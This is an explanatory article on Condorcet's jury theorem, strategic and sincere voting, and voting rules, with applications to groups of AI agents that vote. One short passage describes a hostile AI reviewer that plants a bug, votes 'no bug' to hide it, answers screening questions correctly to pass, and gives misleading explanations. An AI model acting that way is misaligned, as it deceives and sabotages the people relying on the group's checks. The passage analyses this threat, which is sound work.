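# Strategic and adversarial voters in AI agent groups: when the jury theorem's guarantee fails

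## What does the jury theorem promise, and what does it assume about voters?

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns groups that choose between two options by majority vote. If every voter is right more often than wrong and the voters err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its reliability rises towards certainty as the group grows. Political theorists use the theorem to defend democracy, and engineers use it to justify letting several computer programs vote on an answer. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) mentions systems that identify COVID-19 and detect colon cancer in this way.

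The programs that vote now include AI agents, which raise a difficulty that economists first noticed with human juries. The theorem assumes that voters report what they believe, but a voter may misreport its belief because it thinks the group will decide better if it votes against its own evidence, or because it wants the group to decide wrongly.

### The sum behind the theorem

Let n be the number of voters, odd so that no ties occur, and let p be the probability that any one of them is right. A correct majority needs at least (n + 1)/2 correct votes. Adding up the probabilities of every such outcome gives the probability that the majority is right:

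$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here k is the number of correct votes, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which k of the n voters are correct. If each voter is correct with probability p = 0.6, then in a group of three, all three are correct with probability 0.216 and exactly two are correct with probability 0.432, so the majority is correct with probability 0.648. That probability rises to about 0.75 with 11 voters and about 0.98 with 101.

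The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares each vote to a toss of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share of correct votes settles near p, the probability that a single vote is correct. Since p is above one half, the share is too, and the majority is right. This explains why a very large group is almost certain to be right, but not why each increase in group size helps.

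For that, Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof. Add two voters to an odd group. They can change the result only if a single vote separated the two sides. Either the majority was wrong by one vote and both newcomers are right, or it was right by one vote and both newcomers are wrong. When p exceeds one half the rescue is more probable than the upset, and with n = 2m + 1 the net gain is

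$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\, p^{m+1} (1-p)^{m+1} (2p-1)$$

At p = 0.6, going from one voter to three raises the probability of a correct majority from 0.60 to 0.648, a gain of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048. The last factor, 2p − 1, is negative when p is below one half. At p = 0.4, a majority of three is right with probability 0.352, and adding more voters lowers that further.

Shteingart and colleagues also show that majority rule is the best way to combine such votes if the two options are equally likely beforehand. Each vote shifts the log odds by the same amount, log(p/(1 − p)), towards the option it favours, so counting votes adds up the evidence. This no longer holds if votes don't reflect the voters' evidence.

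### What has to hold

The jury theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Whether a program contains a bug is such a question, but a matter of taste may not be. Some questions are also too vague as stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a presidential election, where it is unclear whether voters should pick the candidate who best promotes the public good or the one who best satisfies citizens' preferences.

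Voters must also be competent, meaning that p exceeds one half whichever option is correct. An average above one half across the two cases is not enough. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which citizens vote on a restrictive COVID-19 policy after each receives a noisy signal that the risk is high or low. When the risk is high, 90% of them receive the "high" signal. When it is low, 60% still do. If the two situations are equally likely, a citizen who follows the signal is right 65% of the time, but a large electorate of such citizens votes "high" in both situations and is right only half the time. Competence can vary between voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, large groups still approach certainty if everyone's competence stays above one half by some fixed margin, although adding a much weaker voter can make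 a small group less reliable.

The theorem also assumes that voters' errors are independent. Voters who share evidence or training tend to make the same mistakes, even when they vote by secret ballot. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers built on one AI model vote on who is speaking in recordings of city council meetings. Individually, they are right in 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of cases, and their majority vote is right in 87.7%. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right in about 94%. The paper describes the correlation as weak, which is hard to reconcile with so large a shortfall.

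The remaining assumption, that each vote reports the voter's judgement, is the subject here. It is easy to overlook because the formal theorem is stated only in terms of votes, and a voter counts as correct when its vote matches the correct option. People usually know only how good a voter's judgement is, for instance how often an AI agent answers similar questions correctly when tested alone. Using that figure as p in the formula assumes that the agent will vote as it judges. If this assumption fails, a group of excellent judges can produce votes that are worse than coin tosses. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, pointed out that most proofs of the theorem made an assumption of this kind without saying so.

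### Ways of casting a vote

Suppose several reviewers vote on whether a program contains a bug. Each runs its own test and sees only its own result. That result is the reviewer's private signal, meaning evidence that only one voter sees.

A reviewer votes informatively if it follows its signal, voting "bug" after a failed test and "no bug" after a pass. It votes sincerely if it picks the option that looks better given everything it knows, as though it alone were deciding for the group. The two votes are often the same, but they can differ because a sincere vote also takes background knowledge into account. Suppose one program in twenty has a bug and the test gives the correct result 80% of the time. After a failed test, the probability of a bug is still only about 17%, because false alarms on sound programs outnumber real finds. The sincere vote is therefore "no bug", even though the informative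 vote is "bug". If half of all programs had bugs, both votes after a failed test would be "bug".

Neither informative nor sincere voting is reliable in general. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) shows that informative voting leads to the decision a fully informed majority would want only if the share of votes needed to win suits the distribution of signals. In one of its cases, where sincere voters also vote informatively, that share must be between 20% and 80%.

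Strategic voting means choosing the vote that best serves one's goal, given how one expects the others to vote. In an election with three candidates, for example, a supporter of the weakest one may vote for the runner-up to keep out the candidate she likes least. Strategy can matter even when there are only two options and all the voters want the group to get the answer right, because a vote affects the outcome only when the voter is pivotal, meaning that her vote changes the group's decision. In a group of eleven, a reviewer is pivotal when the other ten split five against five. If p = 0.6 and the others vote as they judge, this happens about 20% of the time. In a group of 101, the chance of an even split among the others is about 1%. A voter who cares only about the outcome can disregard every case except the even split, and that split is itself evidence about the right answer.

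Game theorists ask which ways of voting would be stable among such voters. They call a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium, or just an equilibrium, if no voter can gain by deviating alone. An equilibrium can still lead to bad decisions. For example, if eleven reviewers all vote "no bug" on every program, whatever their tests show, none can change the result alone, so their votes form an equilibrium even though they ignore the tests. By contrast, Austen-Smith and Banks found that sincere voting by everybody is not an equilibrium in their model, even though all the voters want the better option.

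An adversarial voter wants the group to decide wrongly. An example is a reviewer that planted a bug and votes "no bug" because it knows the bug is there.

### How groups of AI agents vote

A large language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A language-model agent is a program that uses such a model to choose its messages, votes or actions. The program usually stores earlier steps and may let the model use tools such as a search engine. The members of a group are often copies of one model with different instructions.

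In the simplest arrangement, several agents answer a question separately and the most common answer wins. In the other common arrangement, the agents discuss the question before voting, which involves many more design choices. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) varied one of these, the rule for reaching a decision, and held the rest fixed. Each group had three agents running on the same model, Meta's Llama 3 (2024), which was tested in a smaller and a larger version. Each agent played an expert persona that the model had invented for the task. The agents took turns to answer and could remember at most two earlier rounds.

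Under the voting rules, the agents discussed for three rounds and then chose among the final answers. Kaesberg and colleagues tried four kinds of ballot:

- simple voting, with one vote per agent;
- ranked voting, in which each agent orders the answers from best to worst;
- cumulative voting, in which each agent divides a budget of points among them;
- approval voting, in which each agent endorses as many as it likes.

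A tie sent the agents back for another round. Under the consensus rules there was no separate ballot. Each agent stated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended once more than half, more than 66%, or all of the agents agreed. (With three agents, the first two thresholds both come to two agents, and they behaved almost alike.)

Voting did better on reasoning tasks, by 13.2 percentage points on average, and consensus did better on knowledge tasks, by 2.8. The first figure is somewhat suspect. It averages gaps of 26.4 points on a set of murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on questions that need several steps of inference. The reading comprehension gap persisted with the larger model, but the murder-mystery gap vanished because that model no longer failed to follow the instructions under the consensus rules. On four of the six tasks, a single copy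 of the larger model, told to reason step by step, beat the average of both families of group rules.

Copies of one model that have just talked to each other are not independent voters, which helps explain that last result. Other findings in the same experiments also suggest a lack of independence. On the inference questions, accuracy rose slightly as the group grew from one agent to ten and fell slightly as the discussion before the vote grew longer. Forbidding discussion, so that each agent worked alone and saw only the others' answers from the previous round, raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Under approval voting, 59% of discussions on one knowledge test ended without a decision, largely because the agents were agreeable and endorsed so many answers that the vote tied.

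None of these groups contained an agent with a motive to mislead. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus is harder for one agent to manipulate, since the others check each claim, but they did not test this with a manipulator in the group. In their closest test, agents received a deliberately wrong final answer from a different model and objected to it 75% of the time. They objected to irrelevant answers 99% of the time.

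### Error, strategy and hostility

In the simple ballot of those experiments, an agent returned only the number of the answer it was voting for. Such a ballot does not show why a vote is wrong. For example, a reviewer that votes "no bug" on a program that has one may have run its test in good faith and got a false pass. The theorem already allows for this kind of honest error through p, and a larger group tends to outvote it as long as the errors are independent.

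Or the reviewer may have seen the test fail but voted "no bug" anyway because, given how it expected the others to vote, this seemed more likely to lead the group to the right answer. In this case, the reviewer had good evidence and a good goal. Changing the voting rule, or letting the reviewers compare test results before they vote, might remove the motive to vote against the evidence.

A hostile reviewer wants the bug to go unnoticed, so the better it is at finding bugs, the less accurate its vote. If its test is right 80% of the time and it always votes against the result, its vote is right 20% of the time. If it planted the bug itself, its vote is never right. Testing the reviewer alone beforehand may not help, because an agent that means to mislead the group can answer the test questions correctly. Asking it to explain its vote gives the others something to check, but a hostile agent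 can give a misleading explanation too.

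## Why would a voter who wants the right answer vote against its own evidence?

A voter who cares only about the outcome should choose the vote that is best when she is pivotal, even if she rarely is. Austen-Smith and Banks showed that this can lead her to vote against her own signal, although every voter wants the same thing.

This happens because being pivotal carries information. Under majority rule, a voter is pivotal only when the others split evenly, and if they vote as their signals point, their signals are evenly split too. She can't see those signals and usually has no reason to think the split has occurred, but she only has to ask what would probably be true if it had. Sometimes the signals the others would then hold, combined with her own, favour the option her own signal points against.

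Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, conclude that a rational committee member should presume her vote is decisive. The presumption makes no difference if the best decision given her signal alone is still best given an even split among the other votes. If the two decisions differ, she does better to ignore her signal.

### Three voters and a biased signal

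Han and colleagues' COVID-19 example is easiest to follow with three voters, who decide by majority whether to accept the restrictive policy. Accepting is right only if the risk is high. As before, high and low risk are equally likely, and each voter independently receives a High signal with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low.

A voter deciding alone would follow her signal. After a High signal, the probability that the risk is high is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, so she would accept. After a Low signal, it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, so she would reject. Sincere and informative voting are therefore the same here.

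Now suppose that she votes with two others who both follow their signals. Her vote counts only if one of them has a High signal and the other a Low one. The probability of that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if the risk is high and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 if it is low. High signals are so common when the risk is high that a split between the other two suggests that it is low. If her own signal is High, the probability of high risk, given that she is pivotal, is

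$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.18}{0.9 \times 0.18 + 0.6 \times 0.48} = \frac{0.162}{0.450} = 0.36$$

She should therefore reject, although she would have accepted if she were deciding alone. With a Low signal the same calculation gives about 0.09, so she should reject then too. Her best reply to two sincere voters is to reject regardless of her signal.

Listing the possible combinations of the three signals and what each implies helps show how much this improves the group's decisions.

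| High signals among the three | Probability if risk is high | Probability if risk is low | Probability of high risk given these signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.216 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.243 | 0.432 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.288 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.02 |

If all three vote sincerely, the group accepts when at least two signals are High. The group is right with probability 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972 if the risk is high, but only 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352 if the risk is low. The average is 66.2%, barely better than the 65% a single voter gets by following her signal.

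If one voter always rejects, the group accepts only when both of the others have High signals. It is right with probability 0.9² = 0.81 if the risk is high and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if it is low, which averages 72.5%. Her deviation makes the group less accurate when the risk is high but improves its accuracy by more when the risk is low, so voting against her evidence helps everyone.

This arrangement is an equilibrium. Each of the two sincere voters is now pivotal only when the other has a High signal. The probability of high risk is then 0.69 if her own signal is High and 0.27 if it is Low, so she does best to follow it. But the voters have to agree on which one of them always rejects. If all three conclude that they should reject whatever they see, the group rejects every time and is right only half the time. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich similarly warn that voting against one's signal may help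 only if a single member does it.

Voters who can't assign roles could all randomise in the same way. In the symmetric equilibrium for this example, each voter rejects after a Low signal and accepts after a High signal about 88% of the time. The group is right 67.3% of the time, slightly better than with sincere voting but well short of 72.5%. Han and colleagues doubt that real voters would manage either solution, since they would have to agree on the same odds or on who casts the contrary votes.

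The group does better if it changes the rule and accepts only when all three vote to accept. If all three vote sincerely, the group is right with probability 0.729 when the risk is high and 1 − 0.216 = 0.784 when it is low, an average of about 0.757. No voter now has a reason to vote against her own signal. Her vote changes the outcome only when the other two both have High signals. In that case, the probability of high risk is 0.77 if her signal is High, so she should accept, and 0.36 if it is Low, so she should reject.

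The figure of 0.36 appears under both rules because the evidence is the same in both cases, two High signals and one Low. Majority rule makes the group accept on that evidence, which is the wrong choice, and a pivotal voter with a High signal can correct it by voting against her signal. The stricter rule makes the group reject, so she has nothing to correct. No other way of using the three signals does better, since this rule accepts exactly when high risk is more likely than not. (Requiring unanimity suits these numbers, but in a large jury it can do a great deal of harm.)

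### When sincere voting is stable

The same reasoning covers groups of any size and any threshold. Let the group accept if at least k of its n members vote to accept. Write h for the probability of a High signal when the risk is high, l for its probability when the risk is low, and π for the prior probability of high risk. If j of the n signals are High, the odds in favour of high risk are

$$R(j) = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \left(\frac{h}{l}\right)^{j} \left(\frac{1-h}{1-l}\right)^{n-j}$$

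When everyone else follows their signals, a pivotal voter knows that k − 1 of the others have High signals. If hers is High too, the total is k, and she should accept only if R(k) is at least 1. If hers is Low, the total is k − 1, and she should reject only if R(k − 1) is at most 1. So following one's signal is an equilibrium exactly when

$$R(k) \ge 1 \ge R(k-1)$$

In the example, R(3) is 3.375 and R(2) is 0.5625, so a threshold of three meets the condition but a threshold of two does not. *Commitee decisions* (Laslier and Weibull, 2006) proves a version of this condition that also covers cases where one error is worse than the other. For example, if wrongly rejecting is twice as bad as wrongly accepting, accepting is right once the odds of high risk reach 1 to 2, so 1/2 replaces 1 in the condition.

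The condition is that k High signals justify accepting and k − 1 don't, which also makes k the best threshold for a group whose members all follow their signals. Austen-Smith and Banks proved that, for voters who are equally competent and share the same goals and prior beliefs, following one's signal is an equilibrium under a given threshold if and only if no other threshold would make better use of the signals. A voter in such a group therefore has a motive to vote against its evidence only when the threshold is badly chosen.

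Under majority rule, sincere voting is an equilibrium for any odd number of voters when the two options are symmetric, meaning that signals are right with the same probability p in both situations, the two situations are equally likely, and both errors are equally bad. An even split among the other voters is then equally probable in either situation. *Information Aggregation and The Wisdom of Crowds* (Wolitzky, 2022) applies Bayes' rule to equally accurate signals and shows that the terms for the split cancel, which leaves the voter with the prior and her own signal. In the paper's example, the prior is strong enough to override the signal, so sincere voting is not an equilibrium. When the two situations are equally likely, the prior favors neither and only the signal remains. The usual illustrations of the jury theorem don't show the problem because they assume this symmetry, with every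 voter right 60% of the time whatever the truth.

An uneven prior is enough to make sincere voting waste the group's evidence. Suppose only one program in twenty has a bug and the reviewers' tests are right 80% of the time. Each reviewer's sincere vote is then "no bug", even after a failed test. If eleven reviewers all vote this way, the group gives the right answer for about 95% of programs but makes no use of its tests. Each failure multiplies the odds of a bug by four and each pass divides them by four, so from starting odds of 1 to 19, the combined tests make a bug more likely than not once there are three more failures than passes, or seven failures out of eleven.

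Suppose the group declares a bug only if at least seven reviewers vote for one. A reviewer whose test failed is pivotal when six other tests failed and four passed, which puts the odds at 64 to 19 in favour of a bug. She should therefore follow her signal and vote "bug", even though her private judgement would have been "no bug". It is an equilibrium for all eleven to vote as their tests indicate, and the group is then right about 99.6% of the time. Unfortunately, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to vote "no bug".

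Sincere voting can also become unstable when signals are more accurate in one situation than in the other, depending on the size of the group. In one of Laslier and Weibull's examples, signals are right 70% of the time in one situation and 80% in the other. For instance, a test might fail on 70% of programs with a bug and pass 80% of sound ones, with half of all programs having bugs. With up to seven reviewers, majority rule is the best threshold and sincere voting is stable. With nine, sincere voting is no longer stable. A reviewer whose test passed is pivotal when four of the other eight tests failed. Eight tests would typically produce one or two failures on a sound program and five or six on a faulty one, so four failures suggest a bug. Even counting her own pass, the probability of a bug is about 53%, so she should vote "bug".

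Laslier and Weibull show that if the two accuracies differ at all, sincere majority voting is never an equilibrium above some group size. Each additional pair of opposed signals shifts the odds slightly in the same direction, and enough pairs together outweigh any single signal.

The equivalence between a well-chosen threshold and stable honest voting no longer holds if some voters are better judges than others. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, describe a committee with one member who is always right and two who are right two-thirds of the time. If all three vote according to their signals under majority rule, the committee is right eight times out of nine, and it would do worse if only one of the weaker members ignored her signal. But if one of them always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel out, the expert decides,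 and the committee is always right. So honest voting can be an equilibrium even when the group could do much better.

### What Austen-Smith and Banks did and did not claim

Their basic model is close to the jury theorem's own setting. There are two options and two possible states of the world, and a different option is better in each state. All voters want the better option and start with the same beliefs. Each voter receives one of two private signals, independently of the others given the state. The signals are equally accurate for all voters, but may be more accurate in one state than in the other. Everyone then votes simultaneously, without talking, under a rule that compares the number of votes for an option with a fixed threshold.

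Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich point out that Austen-Smith and Banks, like most who followed them, assume that a signal is right more than half the time in both states. The COVID-19 example does not meet this condition when the risk is low, but the reversal can also occur when the condition holds. If the probability of a High signal under low risk falls from 0.6 to 0.4, a pivotal voter among three with a High signal should put the probability of high risk at only 0.46, and so should still reject. Less accuracy is at stake in this case, because sincere majority voting is right 81% of the time and requiring all three votes to accept raises this to about 83%.

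Austen-Smith and Banks showed that sharing a goal does not guarantee that voters will vote sincerely. They concluded that nobody had yet satisfactorily explained why majorities of rational voters should invariably do better than individuals. This does not imply that such majorities do worse than individuals, or that strategic voting harms the group. In the three-voter example, strategic voting raised accuracy from 66.2% to 72.5%.

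When voters all want the group to be right, some equilibrium is at least as accurate as sincere voting. The most accurate set of strategies is an equilibrium, because no voter can make the group more accurate by deviating from it. So if sincere voting would make a large group almost certain to be right, some equilibrium would too. But voters may not find that equilibrium, and may settle on another in which they all ignore their signals.

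The argument also did not show that anyone actually votes this way. It describes what a voter would do if they knew how accurate the signals were, expected the others to vote honestly, and drew the right conclusion from being pivotal. According to Wolitzky, the extent to which people do this is controversial.

### Does it matter if single votes rarely count?

A sensible voter can base her decision on the case where her vote is pivotal, even if that case is rare, because rarity does not in itself change which vote is better. In Laslier and Weibull's formula, the gain from voting one way instead of the other is the probability of being pivotal multiplied by the benefit when pivotal. A low probability shrinks the gain but can't reverse its sign. In small groups, the probability isn't very low. In the three-voter example, a voter facing two sincere voters is pivotal a third of the time.

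In larger groups, a voter is less likely to be pivotal, but being pivotal is usually stronger evidence about the right answer. With 101 voters and the same COVID-19 signals, the other hundred split evenly about 1% of the time if the risk is low, and about 5 times in a trillion trillion if it is high. A pivotal voter could therefore be practically certain that the risk is low, whatever her own signal.

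The objection has more force if voters care about anything besides the outcome. With the earlier tests, which catch 70% of bugs and pass 80% of sound programs, a reviewer in a group of nine who always votes "bug" raises the group's accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points if everyone else votes honestly. In a group of 101, the gain is about two in a million. Even the slightest dislike of misreporting would outweigh that, as would the effort of doing the calculation. Laslier and Weibull prove more generally that, however weak the voters' preference for honesty, sincere voting becomes the only equilibrium once the group is large enough, and the probability of a wrong majority decision goes to zero as the group grows. They show that publishing the votes afterwards has the same effect if voters care about their reputation for having been right.

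That result restores the jury theorem's guarantee for large groups, but only where signals are right more than half the time in both states. With the COVID-19 signals, a large electorate of voters who prefer to vote honestly would keep accepting the policy whatever the risk.

In *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, a draft of an article published in 2017, Acharya and Meirowitz (2014) question a different step, the inference from a split vote to split signals. Their voters don't know how many of the others don't care about the result and ignore the evidence when they vote. An even split in a large election could then mean that the signals were evenly divided, or that many people voted more or less at random. If signals usually favour the truth by a clear margin, the second explanation is far more likely. A voter then learns little about the right answer from the split, so she does best to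 follow her own signal.

Acharya and Meirowitz show that a very small change to the standard model makes sincere voting an equilibrium in a sufficiently large election. There must be some chance, however tiny, that more than half of the voters are indifferent, and these voters must divide their votes in just the right proportion, though they have no reason to do so. They present this as an argument about large electorates, and note that many scholars who doubt that people vote against their information in national elections find it plausible in juries and committees.

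## How much accuracy does strategic voting cost, and which rules avoid the loss?

The best-known estimate of the lost accuracy comes from a model of juries. Many courts require a unanimous vote to convict, on the theory that a whole jury is unlikely to be wrong about an innocent person. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that strategic jurors undo this protection. In their model, the unanimity rule can lead juries to convict many innocent defendants and acquit many guilty ones, and a larger jury may convict the innocent more often than a smaller one.

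### The unanimous jury

Suppose the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each juror independently receives a signal that is right with probability p = 2/3. The jurors vote once, in secret, without talking. They all want the right verdict and consider both kinds of error equally bad, so each prefers to convict if the probability of guilt is above 1/2.

If all jurors follow their signals, the jury convicts an innocent defendant only when every signal is wrong. That happens 3.7% of the time with three jurors and 0.14% of the time with six. But a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote guilty, since a single vote for innocence acquits. Suppose a juror in a jury of six has an innocent signal. Her vote matters only when the other five have guilty signals. One of those cancels hers, and each of the remaining four doubles the odds of guilt, so the probability of guilt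 is 16/17, or 94%, and she should vote guilty.

If every juror with an innocent signal reasoned this way, however, all would vote guilty regardless of the evidence. Their votes would then carry no information, and a juror with an innocent signal should go back to following it. The equilibrium lies in between. Jurors with guilty signals always vote guilty, and jurors with innocent signals vote guilty with a probability s that leaves them indifferent. Any one juror then votes guilty with probability

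$$v_G = p + (1-p)s \quad \text{or} \quad v_I = (1-p) + ps$$

depending on whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. A pivotal juror with an innocent signal weighs that signal against n − 1 guilty votes, and she is indifferent when

$$(1-p)\,v_G^{\,n-1} = p\,v_I^{\,n-1}$$

Taking the (n − 1)th root of both sides and solving for s gives

$$s = \frac{p - r(1-p)}{rp - (1-p)}, \qquad r = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

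With three jurors, r is the square root of 2 and s is about 0.32. With six, r is about 1.149 and s is about 0.66. The jury convicts an innocent defendant with probability v_I to the power n, which is 16% for three jurors and 21% for six. *Strategic Reasoning in Jury Decisions*, by Çelebi and Penczynski, gives the same equilibrium figures, although six-person juries in the laboratory convicted the innocent far less often.

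As the jury grows, s approaches 1 and the chance of convicting an innocent defendant approaches ((1 − p)/p)^(p/(2p − 1)), which is 25% here.

| Jurors | s | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted | Correct verdicts, strategic voting | Correct verdicts, sincere voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 16.4% | 46.3% | 65.0% | 63.0% |
| 6 | 0.66 | 21.0% | 48.2% | 63.6% | 54.3% |
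| 12 | 0.83 | 23.1% | 49.1% | 63.0% | 50.4% |
| very many | near 1 | 25% | 50% | 62.5% | 50% |

Strategic voting makes these juries more accurate overall. A sincere jury of six convicts so rarely that it almost never convicts an innocent defendant, but it also acquits 91% of guilty ones. Strategic jurors convict somewhat more of the innocent and many more of the guilty. Even so, one juror deciding alone would be right 66.7% of the time, more often than any jury in the table.

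The high rates of wrongful conviction also depend on jurors being willing to convict on barely better than even odds. Çelebi and Penczynski translate Blackstone's maxim, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer, into a conviction threshold of 91%. At that threshold, the right-hand side of the indifference condition is ten times larger. A strategic jury of twelve then convicts only 0.3% of innocent defendants, but also only 8% of guilty ones.

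If the same twelve jurors needed only eight votes to convict, voting according to their own signals would be an equilibrium, and they would convict 63% of guilty defendants and 1.9% of innocent ones. When one wrongful conviction counts as much as ten wrongful acquittals, this rule reduces the weighted error by 44% compared with acquitting everybody, while unanimity reduces it by 5%. So when the standard of proof is demanding, unanimity harms accuracy mostly by acquitting guilty defendants.

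### Voters or rule?

McLennan (1998) showed that strategic behaviour can't cause the loss when all voters share one goal. His argument, given earlier, is that the most accurate set of strategies is always an equilibrium under any voting rule. The argument also holds if all voters must use the same strategy. If one voter could gain by departing slightly from the best common strategy, all of them could gain by making the same small change, so the strategy wouldn't have been the best.

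Under unanimity, though, the best available strategies aren't very good. Suppose m jurors follow their signals and the others always vote guilty. The jury convicts when all m signals point to guilt, so its accuracy is

$$\frac{1 + p^m - (1-p)^m}{2}$$

At p = 2/3 this is 66.7% when m is one or two, and it falls as m grows. Randomising can't beat the best of these arrangements, because its accuracy is an average over them and worse ones. So a jury that must be unanimous can't do better than one juror, whatever its size and however well its members coordinate. Eleven jurors who follow their signals and decide by majority are right 88% of the time.

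Fabrizi, Lippert and colleagues (2024), in *Unanimity under Ambiguity*, also conclude from McLennan's result that the voting rule causes the poor decisions and that individual and collective rationality don't conflict.

But voters have to settle on the good equilibrium. Under unanimity, everyone voting innocent is always an equilibrium, because no single guilty vote can then convict. Jurors who can't assign roles may also end up with the randomised strategy in the table. With three jurors, that strategy is right 65.0% of the time, while having one juror always vote guilty would raise this to 66.7%. The designer of a group of AI agents can write the roles into the agents' instructions, though this helps only if the agents follow them.

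Jurors may not stay in the randomised equilibrium. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026) report in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* that their companion paper finds that the bad outcome under unanimity rests on unstable equilibria. The three-juror case suggests why. If one juror votes guilty slightly too often, her guilty vote becomes weaker evidence, and the other two do best to follow their innocent signals. Once they do, a guilty vote from both of them outweighs her own innocent signal, so she should always vote guilty, which brings the jury to the better arrangement without any planning.

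McLennan's argument also requires voters who can put a number on the prior probability. Fabrizi and colleagues study jurors who know only a range for it and judge each vote by its worst case within that range. For them, the best common strategy may not be an equilibrium, and in some cases a different strategy would reduce both kinds of error compared with the equilibrium strategy.

Majority rule has a similar problem, which Fabrizi and colleagues attribute to Ellis (2016). Suppose voters know only that the prior probability of guilt is between 30% and 70%, and their signals are right two-thirds of the time. The probability of guilt is then between 46% and 82% after a guilty signal, and between 18% and 54% after an innocent one. When both ranges include 50%, as they do here, Ellis found an equilibrium in which everyone votes at random, so even a huge majority is no more accurate than a coin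 toss.

### Large groups and less demanding rules

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, large juries fail only under the unanimity rule. If conviction requires any fixed share of the votes below 100%, a large strategic jury is almost certain to be right.

Suppose that conviction requires two-thirds of the votes and signals are right 60% of the time. A large sincere jury would acquit nearly everyone, since even a guilty defendant draws only about 60% guilty votes. If jurors with innocent signals vote guilty with probability s, the expected share of guilty votes is 0.6 + 0.4s for a guilty defendant and 0.4 + 0.6s for an innocent one. When s is between 1/6 and 4/9, only the guilty defendant's share exceeds two-thirds, so a large jury will almost always get the verdict right. At s = 0.3, for instance, the shares are 72% and 58%. By McLennan's argument, the best common strategy is an equilibrium,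 so strategic voting can be accurate under a rule where sincere voting is not.

A stricter rule narrows the range for s. If conviction requires 90% of the votes, s has to lie between 0.75 and 0.83. Under unanimity both limits equal 1, and at s = 1 everyone votes guilty, so the votes carry no information.

Other economists reached similar conclusions by different methods. Han and colleagues credit 1998 papers by Wit and Myerson with finding equilibria in which voters randomise and large electorates reach the correct decision. Myerson's version allows for voters who don't know how many others will vote.

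All of these examples use only two kinds of signal, which rules out strong evidence. Real evidence comes in degrees, and this can prevent the loss of accuracy even under the unanimity rule. Di Tillio and colleagues consider jurors whose signals range from strong evidence of innocence to strong evidence of guilt, and who vote guilty if their signal is above some cutoff. If conviction takes k votes, the jury convicts exactly when the k-th highest signal is above the cutoff. When k is a fixed share of a large jury, that signal comes from the middle of the distribution, where chance variation largely disappears as the jury grows. Under unanimity, k is the size of the whole jury, so the verdict depends on the lowest signal.

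The lowest signal in a large jury can still reveal the truth if evidence of innocence can be arbitrarily strong, a condition Di Tillio and colleagues credit to Duggan and Martinelli (2001). For example, suppose that when a defendant is innocent, each juror has a 10% chance of noticing conclusive proof of it, and that jurors who see no such proof vote guilty. A unanimous jury of twelve would convict 28% of innocent defendants, while a jury of fifty would convict only 0.5%. Neither jury would acquit a guilty defendant.

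The finding that larger juries can do worse also depends on the kind of signals jurors receive. Di Tillio and colleagues show that when signals equal the truth plus normally distributed noise, every additional juror makes the equilibrium decision more accurate, even when the jury must be unanimous.

### Sharing evidence before the vote

Voters go against their signals because they have to guess what the others know. If they can tell each other, the problem mostly disappears. Suppose the jurors in the six-person unanimous jury reveal their signals before voting. If at least four signals point to guilt, all six jurors want to convict and can vote that way. The jury is then right 79% of the time, compared with 63.6% when jurors vote strategically without talking. The formal voting rule hardly matters after this discussion because the final vote is unanimous.

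Honest reporting is an equilibrium among voters with the same goal and the same beliefs. They all want the decision that best fits the pooled evidence, and a false report would only lead the others to act on a wrong count. Laslier and Weibull prove a version of this for a straw vote, in which members cast a trial ballot and see the totals before voting for real. Honest reporting remains an equilibrium when members differ slightly in how they weigh the two kinds of error. With larger differences, members with extreme views may hide their evidence, and opposed goals make this worse. Even among like-minded members, there are also many uninformative equilibria, because no one gains by reporting honestly if everyone expects the straw vote to be meaningless.

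Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) went further and defended unanimity. He gave general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium if jurors can communicate or a divided jury leads to a mistrial. He found that unanimity then does better than any other rule.

Mistrials help because a vote against conviction no longer acquits the defendant. If three jurors each have a signal that is right two-thirds of the time, and a split vote leads to a new trial with three new jurors, sincere voting produces a correct final verdict 89% of the time. A juror with an innocent signal who would be the lone dissenter should still dissent, because joining the others would convict a defendant who is guilty with probability 67%, while a retrial will be right 89% of the time. Retrials take longer, with an average of three trials and nine jurors per case, but a single majority vote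 by nine jurors would be right only 86% of the time.

A group of AI agents could do something similar by passing split decisions to a fresh group. But the calculation assumes that the new voters' errors are independent of the first group's, which is doubtful if both groups are copies of the same model looking at the same material.

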